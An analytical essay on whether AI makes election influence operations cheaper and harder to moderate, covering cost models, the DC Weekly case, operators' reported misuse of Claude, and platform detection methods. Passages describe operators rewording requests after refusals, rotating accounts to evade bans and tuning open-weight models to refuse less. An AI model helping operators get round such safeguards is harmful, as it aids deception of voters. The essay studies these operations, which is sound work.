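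Simon and Altay conclude that people have overestimated AI's influence on elections, whereas DiResta leaves the size of the effect open. Her position is safer in late 2026, because most of the evidence for small effects predates the current tools. In *The Persuasion Machine* (Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand, 2026), she also discusses research in which conversations with AI shifted voters' preferences between candidates. An influence operation could in principle hold such conversations.

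Haugen and her critics agree that content has become cheap but disagree about whether whole operations have. The answer depends largely on whether AI now also reduces the cost of accounts, staff and distribution. If operators still have to pay influencers or spend months building credible personas, "super, super cheap" is an exaggeration.

Haugen and her critics also disagree about detection. She expects some variants of a message to get past any filter that judges posts one by one, while her critics expect platforms to find the accounts behind the posts, however they are worded. Resolving the disagreement would require knowing what share of variants a platform misses, how long those stay up and how often the platform removes the whole network anyway.

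The effect on voters is the hardest of these questions to settle, partly because the two sides may mean different things by it. The sceptics mostly ask whether false content changes beliefs or votes. An operation can fail that test and still shape what people argue about for a week. Storm-1516's invented stories about Zelenskyy's spending, for example, took up an average of about 8% of the conversation about him on X, according to the Clemson researchers interviewed by Jackson and Hendrix.

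## How far AI lowers the cost of an operation

Haugen compares today's prices with those of 2016, when the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, had employees pose as Americans online. Meduza (2018) put the company's staff at about 500 and its budget at about $1 million a month. BBC's *Russia-Trump inquiry* reprints the US indictment of February 2018, in which prosecutors put the monthly budget at more than $1.25 million by September 2016. They also described day and night shifts, which let staff post when Americans were awake.

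This money paid for Project Lakhta, a wider programme that also targeted people in Russia, Ukraine and the European Union. The US Department of Justice put the project's proposed budget at more than $35 million between January 2016 and June 2018, and said only part of it went on the United States. Prosecutors didn't give the exact share, but they counted more than 80 employees on the team targeting Americans in July 2016. If spending was proportional to headcount, that team's work cost roughly $200,000 a month, about a sixth of the total.

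The project's accounts show that some of that spending went on activists, advertisements, domain names and proxy servers, which hide where an internet connection comes from, rather than on writing. Writing may not have taken up much of the staff's time either. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, a team of 400 published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at the operation's height. Press reports collected by Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, suggest that workers at the agency and a related outfit wrote between 5 and 25 posts an hour. Even at the slowest of those rates, five full-time writers could have produced 1,000 short posts a week. The other staff presumably worked on other audiences, made images, ran accounts or managed people, unless the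 count of 1,000 leaves out most of the short comments.

### Musser's model of what a post costs

Micah Musser, a researcher at Georgetown University, models the cost of short social media posts, starting with those written by people. A post costs *w*/*L*, where *w* is the writer's hourly wage and *L* is the number of posts they write in an hour. Musser takes the wages from job advertisements and press reports, including one by a journalist at the St Petersburg news site Fontanka who applied for such a job in 2022 and got an offer. The job paid between $1.41 and $2.78 an hour for 200 comments a shift. Across all the reports, a post cost between six cents and $1.91, with an average of 44 cents.

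If a language model writes the posts and nobody checks them, the only running cost is the model itself. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and Musser assumes 40 tokens a post. At 2023 prices that came to a quarter of a cent or less, and Musser allows up to 2.4 cents for an operator who runs the model on rented or purchased machines. Full automation was therefore already far cheaper than human writing. But Musser thought that most operators would still want somebody to read each post before it went out, so the main version of the model has a worker reviewing drafts:

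cost per usable post = (*w*/(*aL*) + *m*) / *u*

Here *a* is how many times faster the worker can generate and review a draft than write a post from scratch, *m* is the cost of running the model for one draft, and *u* is the share of drafts good enough to use. Dividing by *u* accounts for the cost of rejected drafts. If only half are usable, the operator pays for two drafts for every published post.

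AI saves money when this figure is lower than *w*/*L*. Since *m* is tiny, that happens roughly when *a* × *u* is greater than 1. For example, if a worker reviews drafts four times as fast as they write, AI saves money when more than about one draft in four is usable.

Nobody outside these operations knows the true values, so Musser drew 10,000 random combinations from plausible ranges, with *a* anywhere between 2 and 10. On average, AI began to save money when 25% of drafts were usable, but this break-even point ranged from 12% to 51%, depending almost entirely on how fast people could review drafts. With a model that produced usable text three-quarters of the time, an operator who published ten million posts would save about $3 million, or two-thirds of the cost of writing them without AI. Musser estimated that a highly reliable model would save at most about 70%.

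Models passed the break-even point years ago. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) used OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, to write 18 propaganda articles. By Musser's count, all but two made the intended point, a usable share of 89%.

The saving looks smaller, however, as a share of the Russian budget. At 44 cents each, ten million posts would have cost $4.4 million, an eighth of the $35 million that Project Lakhta proposed to spend over two and a half years. Saving $3 million of that would have cut the total by about 9%. The share could be higher. According to a press report that Musser cites, the agency had a budget of $10 million in 2014 and paid out half of it in cash, probably as wages. If every employee was a writer, which is certainly an exaggeration, a 70% saving on wages would have cut the whole budget by 35%. On these figures,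 AI that only wrote posts would have made the 2016 operation between a tenth and a third cheaper.

Musser similarly notes that maintaining many fake accounts often costs more than producing content. The cost model also doesn't account for the quality of the text. Human operators often paste the same text repeatedly to save time, which helps investigators find them, and they make mistakes in English that give them away. A language model largely avoids both problems, so it may be worth using even where it saves little money.

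### One million posts at 2026 prices

Musser's formula can give a rough price for an operation today. Suppose an operator wants one million posts over a year, and that:

- a worker earns $5 an hour and can write 15 posts an hour, both near the middle of Musser's ranges;
- the same worker can review 90 drafts an hour;
- nine drafts in ten are usable;
- each draft uses 500 tokens, including the instructions to the model, at $10 per million tokens, which comes to half a cent.

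The token price is a round figure for a capable model and doesn't come from any company's price list.

Writing a million posts by hand costs $333,000, or 33 cents each. If AI drafts them and a human reviews the drafts, a million usable posts cost $67,000, or 6.7 cents each, a saving of 80%. The reviewer's time accounts for about $62,000 of the $67,000, and the model for less than $6,000. The total would rise to $117,000 if tokens cost ten times as much, still 65% less than human writing, and would fall only to $62,000 if tokens were free.

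Further cuts in the price of AI therefore hardly matter to an operator who still pays a reviewer. Better models matter more, because once they are good enough the operator can stop reviewing. Without a reviewer, a million usable posts cost less than $6,000, 98% less than writing them by hand, but the operator also publishes about 110,000 bad ones. That may not matter to someone who wants to drown out a conversation, but someone running a few hundred carefully built personas might lose one to a single absurd reply.

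The table also includes an operation's other costs, using invented round figures: 2,000 accounts at $100 each to buy, verify and replace; $200,000 for advertising and paid influencers; and $200,000 for managers and technical staff. In the last column, AI also halves the cost of the accounts and does three-quarters of the managers' and technicians' work.

| Cost over one year | People write | AI writes, people review | AI writes unreviewed and helps run the operation |
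|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | $333,000 | $67,000 | $6,000 |
| Accounts | $200,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Advertising and influencers | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Managers and technical staff | $200,000 | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| Total | $933,000 | $667,000 | $356,000 |
| Saving | | 29% | 62% |

Cutting the cost of posts by 80% reduces the total by only 29%, because posts made up little more than a third of it. The larger saving depends on AI taking over other work. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) says that autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, could "potentially collapse the costs" of deceptive campaigns. In the last column, advertising and influencers make up more than half of the remaining cost. An operator who gave them up could cut the total to about $156,000, but would then have to hope that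 people found the posts by themselves.

### What changed when DC Weekly adopted AI

The most detailed study of a real operation's switch to AI concerns DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and employed journalists who did not exist. In December 2023 the BBC, working with Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, exposed it as part of a Russian operation. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda: Evidence of AI's impact from a state-backed disinformation campaign*, compared the site before and after its operators began using AI. (The study of influencers and political consultants discussed earlier has almost the same title but is a different work.)

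Until 20 September 2023 the operators copied articles, mostly from the right-wing American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and replaced the original outlet's name with their own. From that day they had an OpenAI model rewrite articles, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because one of the first rewritten articles carried a notice that GPT-3 had generated it. Other articles included notes on the slant the operators had requested, such as a cynical tone towards the US government and NATO. The researchers had downloaded nearly everything on the site before the BBC's report came out, and analysed the 22,889 articles posted between April and November 2023.

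After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. The operators had posted much less than usual in the two months before it, so the researchers compared the new output with the busier period before that, which makes the estimate more cautious. If staff and budget stayed the same, each article cost 58% less, close to Musser's two-thirds. But nobody outside the operation knows whether they did. Wack and his colleagues observed output, not spending, and acknowledge that the operators may have made other changes at the same time. The model also helped choose the articles by scoring each possible source for importance.

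The mix of subjects also changed. The researchers used software to estimate how strongly each article dealt with a subject, on a scale from 0 to 1. Between June and October the average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime, while it fell from 0.57 to 0.39 for US domestic news. Both increases remained after the researchers allowed for coverage of Israel and Ukraine, which matters because Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October could otherwise explain more talk of guns.

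They also conclude that the site covered a wider range of subjects, because entropy, a statistical measure of topic diversity, rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers calculated entropy for each article and then took the average, so the measure rises when single articles mix several topics, and it could stay low on a site that ran one article about each of 28 topics. The better evidence for breadth is that the operators started taking articles from mainstream outlets. They had previously needed sources that already had the right slant, but AI let them add the slant to any article.

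To find out whether quality suffered, the researchers picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it, and showed them to American adults chosen to match the population by age, gender and political affiliation. They analysed the answers of 880 people, who rated how far they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the website. Both sets of articles persuaded people, compared with a baseline measure of agreement with the same claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. Ratings of the website's credibility did not differ significantly, and readers were no less willing to share the newer articles.

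On this evidence, the operators more than doubled their output with no measurable loss of quality. The AI articles were compared with copied work, much of it written by professional journalists, so matching it is impressive for an early model. But the experiment can't show how much the operators saved on writers, because the copied work had cost them almost nothing.

Most of the rewritten articles were there to make DC Weekly look like a working newspaper, so that readers would believe the dozen or more invented stories it spread, such as one in which President Zelenskyy bought luxury yachts. People could easily have written the invented stories by hand. AI made the other articles cheaper to produce, which also made the site easier to replace. Within months of the BBC's report, several similar sites had appeared under the names of other American cities.

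### What operators asked Claude to do

By 2026, operators were using AI for much more than rewriting articles. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine cases of influence operations that used Claude, the company's AI model. Anthropic disrupted this misuse between December 2025 and August 2026 and removed the accounts involved. The cases include the Iranian propagandists and the former Sputnik Moldova editor whom DiResta discusses.

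Several cases involved mass production of the kind Musser modelled. According to Anthropic, a French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, supporting different political sides in different countries. The agency could rewrite one news story with opposite slants for two audiences. In Bangladesh, one person working alone used custom software to generate at least 1,500 headlines, 300 false stories and 1,500 image descriptions. At the speeds Musser collected, a person could have written the headlines without AI in 60 to 300 hours. The larger saving probably came from the stories and from the software, which turned the text into videos and scheduled them on YouTube.

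Other operators reduced costs that Musser's model leaves out. An Istanbul technology company used Claude to help build a platform that managed about 1,000 fake accounts on X, aimed mainly at Malaysian politics. The platform made new accounts behave like ordinary users for a while before using them in the operation, and kept changing their internet addresses. It also used census and electoral data to plan messages for each of Malaysia's 222 parliamentary constituencies. In 2016 an operator would have needed programmers and analysts for this.

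In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator at a radio station used Claude to draft contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, score the staff's articles and recommend whom to dismiss. The table above allows for fewer managers because AI can save this kind of personnel work.

An operation that Anthropic linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, had Claude study about 8,400 posts by a real activist, then used it to hold political conversations with his contacts in his name. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise the account was AI-assisted. A good human impersonator could have done this for a few people, but would have needed far longer to learn the activist's style.

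People still did much of the work, and somebody had to pay for it. A committee approved the MEK-linked operation's material. One Iranian operation used dozens of activists and paid to promote its posts on more than 100 channels. Anthropic linked another operation to United Arab Emirates officials and found that the operator had funded the network of about 300 fake influencer accounts that spread its messages. The Central African operation had a real radio station, which the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created and funded in 2017.

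Anthropic doesn't estimate the cost of any of the nine operations. It says some of the work would otherwise have needed a whole team of editors or a fully staffed office, but these are judgements. The company also chose the most notable cases, so typical users may gain less from AI. It sees only what happens on its own service, but it can see what operators type, which gives it a better view of the production stage than researchers get from finding the posts afterwards. Its cases are good evidence that AI now does some of the planning, programming and administration, though they can't show how much money this saves.

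### Bans, refusals and open-weight models

AI companies can make their products more expensive to misuse. They can close an operator's account, which forces the operator to open another, or train the model to refuse, which lowers the share of requests that produce anything usable. Musser adds bans to the formula as a penalty:

cost per usable post = (*w*/(*aL*) + *m* + *λF*) / *u*

*λ* is the chance that the company detects misuse in any one draft, and *F* is what the operator then loses. Musser assumes that getting a new account takes a worker between half an hour and two hours, which costs $6.84 on average. Catching one draft in 1,000 therefore adds only 0.7 cents to the cost of each draft, but catching one in 100 adds about seven cents, which is a significant increase. For a model that is right three-quarters of the time, Musser estimates that the company would have to catch about one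 draft in 25 before the operator went back to human writers.

The Bangladeshi operator used 29 Claude accounts, partly to avoid detection, or roughly one for every 114 headlines, stories and image descriptions. If Anthropic had closed each account and each replacement had taken two hours at the $5 wage in the worked example, a usable post would have cost about 17 cents instead of 6.7. Human writing would still have cost twice as much. The added cost was probably lower, since the operator was also rotating accounts to get around usage limits.

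Refusals have a similar effect. In the worked example, AI saves money until refusals and bad drafts together cut the usable share from 90% to 18%. Refusals can still prevent particular harms. Claude refused to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants, an accusation that could have led the security forces to act against them, and the operator had to fall back on claims from anonymous sources. But when Claude refused parts of a dossier against a Malaysian opposition politician, the operator negotiated milder wording and carried on.

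Before the midterms, researchers at the Brennan Center tested how easily people could get around such safeguards in six popular AI models (Norden and Harris 2026, *The Second AI Election*). In conversation, all six declined to endorse false claims about elections, even under pressure, according to Ahmed. But every tool that the researchers asked for fake images, audio or video produced convincing results.

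Bulk production matters more to an influence operation than a single picture, and the results for bulk requests were better. Lawrence Norden told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that most of the chatbots refused to help produce deceptive material in bulk. Grok, the chatbot built into X, did not refuse. An operator needs only one tool that will produce the material, so the cost of an operation depends largely on the weakest safeguard on the market.

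The researchers repeated their tests on six image generators in October. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that only OpenAI had made real improvements, with ChatGPT now answering such requests with cartoons. Google's and Meta's tools had become easier to misuse since the spring. The tests measured what the tools would produce, not how often the companies later detect and ban people who misuse them, which is how Anthropic stopped the nine operations it described.

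Operators can also avoid the companies by running an open-weight model on their own machines. No one can close their account, and they can train the model further so that it refuses less. This limits what bans can achieve. If an open-weight model gives usable drafts 80% of the time, against 90% for a company's model, and costs the same to run, a million posts in the worked example would cost about $76,000 instead of $67,000. Switching becomes cheaper once bans cost the operator more than that difference of about $8,000.

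Musser reaches the same conclusion on a larger scale. If the best open-weight model is 90% as good as the company's, even perfect monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts. Without an alternative model, monitoring could cost the operator up to $3.5 million. Adapting an open-weight model might cost as little as $600. Training a model from scratch, at an assumed $4.6 million, would make sense only for an operator planning more than about 410 million posts.

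Yet some operators went to a lot of trouble to use Claude. The Iranians, whose country Anthropic blocks, needed foreign phone numbers and software to disguise their location. Perhaps Claude was much better at complicated work such as building account-management software, where a slightly worse model may be of no use. Another explanation, which Musser offers, is that propagandists often choose whatever method is easiest to set up, even when it isn't the cheapest. If so, safeguards are more useful than the formula implies, because some operators will give up or do less when a company makes their work inconvenient. Companies can also warn one another. Anthropic found a network of fake grassroots posts in Kenya after OpenAI told it about an operator who kept coming back.

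### How much cheaper, and how good

Haugen is right that AI makes written content cheap. Posts drafted with AI and reviewed by a person can cost about a fifth as much as posts written by hand, and unreviewed posts cost almost nothing. Her claim is less convincing for an operation as large as the Internet Research Agency, because writing was too small a part of the budget for these savings to matter much. Such an operation would save a lot only if AI also replaced programmers, analysts and managers. The operations Anthropic described suggest that this has begun, but nobody has published financial accounts for any of them.

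"Super, super cheap" best describes small operations that never had a large staff or an advertising budget. The Bangladeshi operator worked alone and posted on free platforms. For someone like that, AI saves a far larger share of total costs than it does for a government that is already paying for a radio station.

The evidence on quality supports a weaker claim than Haugen's. In the DC Weekly experiment, AI-written propaganda was about as persuasive and credible as the copied articles it replaced, so the operators published more without improving or reducing quality. They used a model that is now several generations old, and OpenAI's 2026 finding that real newspapers printed stories by invented journalists suggests that the best AI-written material has improved since.

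The claim "impossible in 2016" is truer of small firms than of governments. An advertising agency could hardly have afforded to run 70 fake news sites in 20 languages for paying clients.

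## Whether many versions of one message get past moderation

Rewording a post helps an operator only if the new versions stay up, which depends partly on how a platform recognises a message it has already decided to remove.

### Comparing one post with another

The simplest method is an exact fingerprint. A formula called a hash function turns a file or text into a short string of characters, and identical inputs always produce identical strings. The platform keeps a list of strings for banned items and checks new uploads against it. This is fast and almost never flags the wrong post. But adding one comma produces a completely different string, so exact fingerprints only catch exact copies.

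Images need a more forgiving method, because apps often compress a picture when somebody forwards it. A perceptual fingerprint records roughly what an image looks like. One common version shrinks the picture to a small grid of grey squares and records whether each square is lighter or darker than the next, which gives a row of, say, 64 ones and zeros. Two copies of a photograph saved at different sizes might differ in three places out of 64, while two unrelated photographs would differ in about 32. The platform picks a cut-off in between. The fingerprint doesn't depend on the caption, so it can link 2,000 posts that put different captions on the same picture. But a newly generated image of the same scene may not match.

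Platforms can use near-duplicate matching to find text posts that closely resemble one already known to break the rules. A standard method splits each post into overlapping sequences of words. It then scores the similarity of two posts by dividing the number of distinct sequences they share by the number of distinct sequences that appear in either post.

The sentence "The library will open at nine on Monday morning" contains seven three-word sequences, from "the library will" to "on Monday morning". Changing "nine" to "ten" alters the three sequences that include that word. The two versions still share four of the ten distinct sequences between them, so they score 4/10, or 0.4. A paraphrase, "On Monday morning the library opens its doors at nine", has eight sequences and shares only "on Monday morning" with the original, so it scores 1/14, or about 0.07. The sentence with the wrong opening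 time scores more than five times as high as the accurate paraphrase.

Longer posts are harder to disguise with small changes. If someone changes one word in the middle of a 100-word post, 95 of its 98 sequences stay the same and the score is still 0.94. Word overlap therefore handles "tweaking the post a little bit" well, if Haugen's phrase is taken literally. Rewriting the whole post does defeat word overlap, and a language model can do that as easily as it can change one word. Some research still focuses on operators who copy. *IO-X* (Shafin, Siddique and Carbunar, 2026) deals with detecting and attributing operations on X that duplicate content. Wholesale rewriting would presumably make such operations harder to find.

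The most flexible method compares meaning. A language model converts each post into a list of several hundred numbers, and texts about similar things get similar lists. Software then calculates the cosine similarity of two lists *a* and *b*, which is (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|). The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have nothing in common. The two sentences that give the library's opening time as nine should get a high score, and so should a good translation of either. Rewording weakens this method least, because an operator who changes the meaning enough to avoid detection is no longer spreading the same message.

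Similarity in meaning is a poor guide to whether a speaker endorses or disputes a claim. The think tank Brookings (2023) used cosine similarity scores to search podcast transcripts for claims that fact-checkers had examined, and kept matches of 0.5 or more because match quality fell rapidly below that. One claim, that anyone can buy a weapon at a gun show without a background check, matched a podcast episode with a score of 0.781. The host had repeated the claim to call it a lie, so a platform that automatically removed everything above 0.5 would have removed the correction.

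Any filter that catches variants of a message needs a cut-off for how similar a post must be. A looser cut-off catches more variants but also flags more innocent posts. Suppose people write ten million posts about an election in a day, and 10,000 of them are variants of a banned message. A filter that catches 95% of the variants and wrongly flags 1% of the other posts will flag 9,500 variants and 99,900 innocent posts. Removing all of those would cause an outcry. A stricter cut-off that wrongly flags only one innocent post in 10,000 would flag about 1,000 innocent posts, but it would also miss more variants.

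Accuracy figures from laboratory tests can hide this problem. If a researcher tests the same filter on a collection in which half the posts are variants, about 99 of every 100 posts it flags will be variants. On the platform, with the same error rates, fewer than nine of every 100 flagged posts would be variants.

All four methods also need a known message to compare with. Until somebody notices a false story, decides that it breaks a rule and adds it to the list, even exact copies of it get through.

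### Twenty variants and one filter

The earlier figure of 64% for 20 variants (1 − 0.95^20) assumes that the filter's mistakes are independent, meaning that a mistake on one variant doesn't change the chance of a mistake on another.

A real filter checks all 20 versions of a message with the same software, so if it catches one it will probably catch most of the others, and if it misses one it will probably miss more. In the extreme case, it catches either all 20 or none. If it still catches 95% of variants on average, the chance that at least one of the 20 survives is only 5%, the same as for a single post. Making variants then doesn't improve the operator's chance of getting the message through, although if one version gets through, they all do.

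Most filters probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose a filter catches each version 99% of the time for 90 out of every 100 messages, but only 59% of the time for the other ten, which are about something new to it. It still catches 95% of versions on average. With 20 versions of each message, at least one gets through for 18% of the familiar messages and almost all of the unfamiliar ones. That is 26% of messages overall, compared with 64% if every version had an independent 95% chance of being caught.

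Large numbers can overcome this, since a 1% miss rate still lets through about 20 of 2,000 variants of a familiar message. But they can't easily overcome a platform that learns from the variants it catches. If the filter misses five of the first 100 variants, and the platform uses the 95 it caught to cut the miss rate to one in 10,000, an average of only 0.19 variants would get through from the remaining 1,900. The platform can also go back and find the five it missed. Haugen's description fits a platform that judges each post without learning from earlier ones, and the worse a platform is at updating its filters, the better the description fits it.

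A post that survives moderation may also have no readers. If an operator posts *n* variants, the platform catches a share *c* of them, and each survivor gets *v* views on average, the operator can expect *n*(1 − *c*)*v* views. With 2,000 variants, a 95% catch rate and three views per surviving post, the expected total is 300 views. One post from an account with 630,000 followers would get more than 30,000 views if one follower in 20 saw it.

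Real networks have had results close to the first of those figures. In October 2022 Twitter gave researchers the posts of six networks that had targeted that year's midterms, three of which it had connected to China and three to Iran. DiResta (2026), in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, reports that the networks produced 705,864 tweets and that 592,333 of them, or 84%, received no likes. People can read a tweet without liking it, so some of these tweets had readers. But DiResta also points out that accounts in a network often promote one another's posts, so even the tweets with likes may have had few from people outside the network. One tweet attracted 31,303 likes, replies and other reactions, and posting a large number of tweets makes such a rare success more likely.

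### Looking at accounts instead of words

Platforms can avoid relying on wording by using behaviour-based detection, which looks for fake networks by how their accounts act. According to DiResta, platforms can see internet addresses, login patterns, device information and connections among accounts, while outside researchers cannot. Rewriting a post, even 2,000 times, doesn't change any of this information.

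One coincidence proves little, so the method counts how many occur. If two people each post ten times a day at random moments over about 1,000 waking minutes, any given post by one has about a 1% chance of falling in the same minute as a post by the other. Over a month of 300 posts, that should happen about three times. If it happens 60 times, something probably connects the accounts. Software can make this comparison for many pairs of accounts, add other links such as a shared device, and look for groups in which nearly everyone is connected to everyone else.

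Once a platform can trace links between accounts, making more variants becomes a risk for the operator. Suppose a filter catches only 5% of posts. If 20 accounts post one variant each, and the filter's chance of catching each is independent, the chance that it catches at least one is again 64%. If investigators can trace that account to the other 19, they can remove every variant, including those the filter missed. Tracing takes people as well as software, so the shortage of investigators that Haugen described at Facebook matters more than the quality of any single filter.

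Genuine groups can look suspicious too. Campaign volunteers share links at agreed times, families share devices, and fans of a television programme all post when it ends. Connections between accounts also don't reliably show who is in charge. DiResta writes that Twitter might conclude from technical signals that somebody was operating a network from China without being able to establish whether the Chinese government directed it.

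AI-run personas could make behaviour a weaker clue that accounts are coordinated. A crude network repeats itself because one person or script controls many accounts. A language model can give each account its own interests, hours and style, and can have it talk to strangers instead of promoting the rest of the network, which leaves fewer links for software to find. Reader Supported News' *An AI-Powered Bot Army on X Spread Pro-Trump and Pro-GOP Propaganda*, a reprint of a 2024 NBC News report, describes accounts that frequently replied to people discussing politicians or divisive issues. They had few followers, but replying to more popular users made them more likely to be seen. Linvill, who led the study, expected operators to get much better at this. The Istanbul company's account-management platform suggests that some have, since it had new accounts behave like ordinary users before it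 put them to work.

Operators can vary what their accounts say more easily than they can hide everything the accounts have in common. Each persona still needs a login, an internet connection and some history, and the software that runs 1,000 personas has to run somewhere. Operators who use a commercial model also leave traces with its provider. In June 2026 OpenAI exposed a network of fake American accounts whose operators wrote their instructions in Simplified Chinese and usually asked for the answers in English. X could not have seen those instructions, and the operators could have hidden them from OpenAI too by using an open-weight model. The swarms that Schroeder and colleagues describe would be hardest to detect if they ran on such models, with infrastructure that nobody could trace to one place.

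### X's removal of 200,000 accounts

X announced on 27 August 2026 that it had found a Chinese "bot farm" of about 200,000 accounts. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reported that roughly 200 of the accounts had tried to turn Americans against AI data centres. Some of their posts claimed the centres were raising electricity prices, and others included AI-generated cartoons of operators getting rich at the public's expense.

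X did not explain how it found the network. Its statement, which Crowdfund Insider's *China Bots Identified as Fomenting Dissent in the US on X* quotes at length, says that the safety team "conducted an investigation" and identified the farm, and that it found the 200 accounts "within this farm". If X found the farm first, that suggests it connected the accounts by something other than what they said about data centres, since 99.9% of the farm's accounts were not among the 200. X could have used shared devices or addresses, or an ordinary search for spam.

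TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* reports that Linvill tried to reconstruct what the 200 accounts had done by searching an archive of suspended accounts for an obscure hashtag that appeared in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January, and identified at least 59 accounts, none of which had received any engagement. Each had posted two or three times before X suspended it. Linvill concluded that no real people had seen the posts.

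His search used the simplest kind of text matching, looking for one shared hashtag, and found fewer than a third of the 200 accounts. The others may have left out the hashtag, or the archive may not have included them. X evidently found accounts that the hashtag search missed, and stopped at least some of them within a few posts. Different wording would have done little to protect those accounts. Linvill also said that OpenAI had identified the same campaign in June. If X suspended the accounts in January, as the dates of the posts suggest, it didn't need OpenAI's help to catch them.

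This detection succeeded, but against an easy target. DiResta calls the network typical of most Chinese operations of the past seven years, with mediocre content and no engagement. Nobody outside X knows what the other 199,800 accounts were doing, how long they lasted or how many similar accounts X missed. X also had a reason to publicise this case, because its owner, Elon Musk, has other companies that depend on data centres. Before Musk bought the company in 2022, Twitter often gave outside researchers the posts it removed. The Stanford Internet Observatory, where DiResta worked, published more than 70 analyses of networks on various platforms between 2019 and 2024.

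On 14 October, X announced another removal, of 13,000 accounts that it linked to Iran, China and Russia. According to *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations* (Sunil, 2026), the company said it had found them through "proactive sweeps and investigations" under its rules against spam and coordinated fake behaviour. This at least confirms that X was looking for networks, not only individual posts. X did not say how many accounts belonged to each country. *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (ABC News, 2026) reports that by the end of the month analysts had found more accounts on X from Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese campaign.

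Other companies remove networks too. Google's *TAG Bulletin* (2025) lists 3,715 YouTube channels that the company closed in a single action in the last quarter of 2025, as part of a continuing investigation into operations linked to China. But removal from one platform doesn't automatically lead to removal from another. Stanford FSI's *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms* describes a search of other platforms for traces of the Russian, Chinese and Iranian networks that Meta took down in 2023. DiResta writes that the Stanford researchers found dozens of the accounts Meta had identified still active on X, 81 of them linked to China. By early 2024, X had largely withdrawn from the arrangements companies used to share such information.

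### Moderation in autumn 2026

In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hate speech. *Midterm elections will likely see increased effects of misinformation* (Gross, 2025) reports that X and YouTube had also cut back on flagging misinformation. Meta's rules against fake networks did not depend on the fact-checking programme, but fact-checkers had helped Facebook label variants of false stories. When a fact-checker rated a story false, Facebook's software could look for near-identical copies and label those as well. Without the rating, the software has nothing to compare the copies with.

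If a platform no longer acts against a false story, every version of it gets through, so the operator would reword it only to hide that many accounts belong to one network. Rewording still matters for messages that the platform tries to stop, such as false voting dates.

Shortly before the midterms, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *US Election Platform Preparedness 2026* (2026) assessed Facebook, Instagram, X, YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok. The institute, which studies extremism and disinformation, described the vote as the first US election with AI built into every major social platform, including its moderation. It found that companies had cut back fact-checking and their safety teams and now relied more on automated systems and users. It accepted that these can cover far more posts than professional staff, but called relying on them during a fast-moving election "an untested proposition".

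Its central complaint was that platforms had disclosed little about how their AI systems work, how they test them or how far the systems have replaced people. Researchers got little or no access to data, and only when a company chose to give it, whereas the EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a legal right to it. Without such data, outsiders can't check a figure like the 95% catch rate used above in the argument about variants. That rate might be about right for a well-known voting hoax and far too high for a new story.

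On 20 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms* that senior lawmakers who oversee intelligence and elections wanted social media companies and AI developers to strengthen their safeguards against foreign influence campaigns, deceptive AI content and false voting information.

### Community notes

X now leaves much of the work of correcting false posts to its users. Under its Community Notes system, volunteers write a short correction and other users rate it. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, a note appears publicly only if people who have disagreed about earlier notes agree that this one is helpful. This makes it hard for one political side to take over the system. Meta and TikTok have adopted the same model, according to Fortune (2025).

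A visible note reduces the reposts and likes a post gets, according to research that the Columbia Journalism Review cites. But Fortune reported on a study of all 1.76 million notes in X's published data from January 2021 to March 2025, which found that more than 90% of them never appeared to users. That figure exaggerates the problem, because several people may write notes for one post and some notes are bad. The share of misleading posts that go uncorrected is a better measure. Before the 2024 election, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 283 misleading posts about the vote and found that 209 (74%) did not display an accurate note (Fortune, 2024).

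Notes can also be withdrawn after users first rate them helpful. This happened to 26% of such notes after other users disagreed, according to a Bloomberg analysis summarised in MediaPost's *Journalists Make Up 'Backbone' Of Community Notes On X*. The figure was 58% (229 out of 392) in a 2024 sample of notes on posts by Russian officials or state media. Genuine disagreement or organised voting by people who wanted the notes gone could explain some of these reversals.

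Variants are harder for Community Notes to cover because each note is attached to a particular post. ProPublica and Columbia University's Tow Center examined more than 200 misleading claims from the first month of the Israel-Hamas war in 2023 and found about 2,000 posts by verified accounts that repeated them, roughly ten for each claim. X can show a note about an image on other posts that contain a matching image, but it has no equivalent for claims that people have reworded.

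Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reports that eight AI bots now write half of the Community Notes on X. In seven months of data, R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that 88.8% of the AI notes that received a verdict were judged helpful, against 68.5% of those written by people. But people still have to rate the notes, and the median time to a verdict was about six hours for both kinds. The Columbia Journalism Review found that well over three-quarters of the notes it analysed were still unrated.

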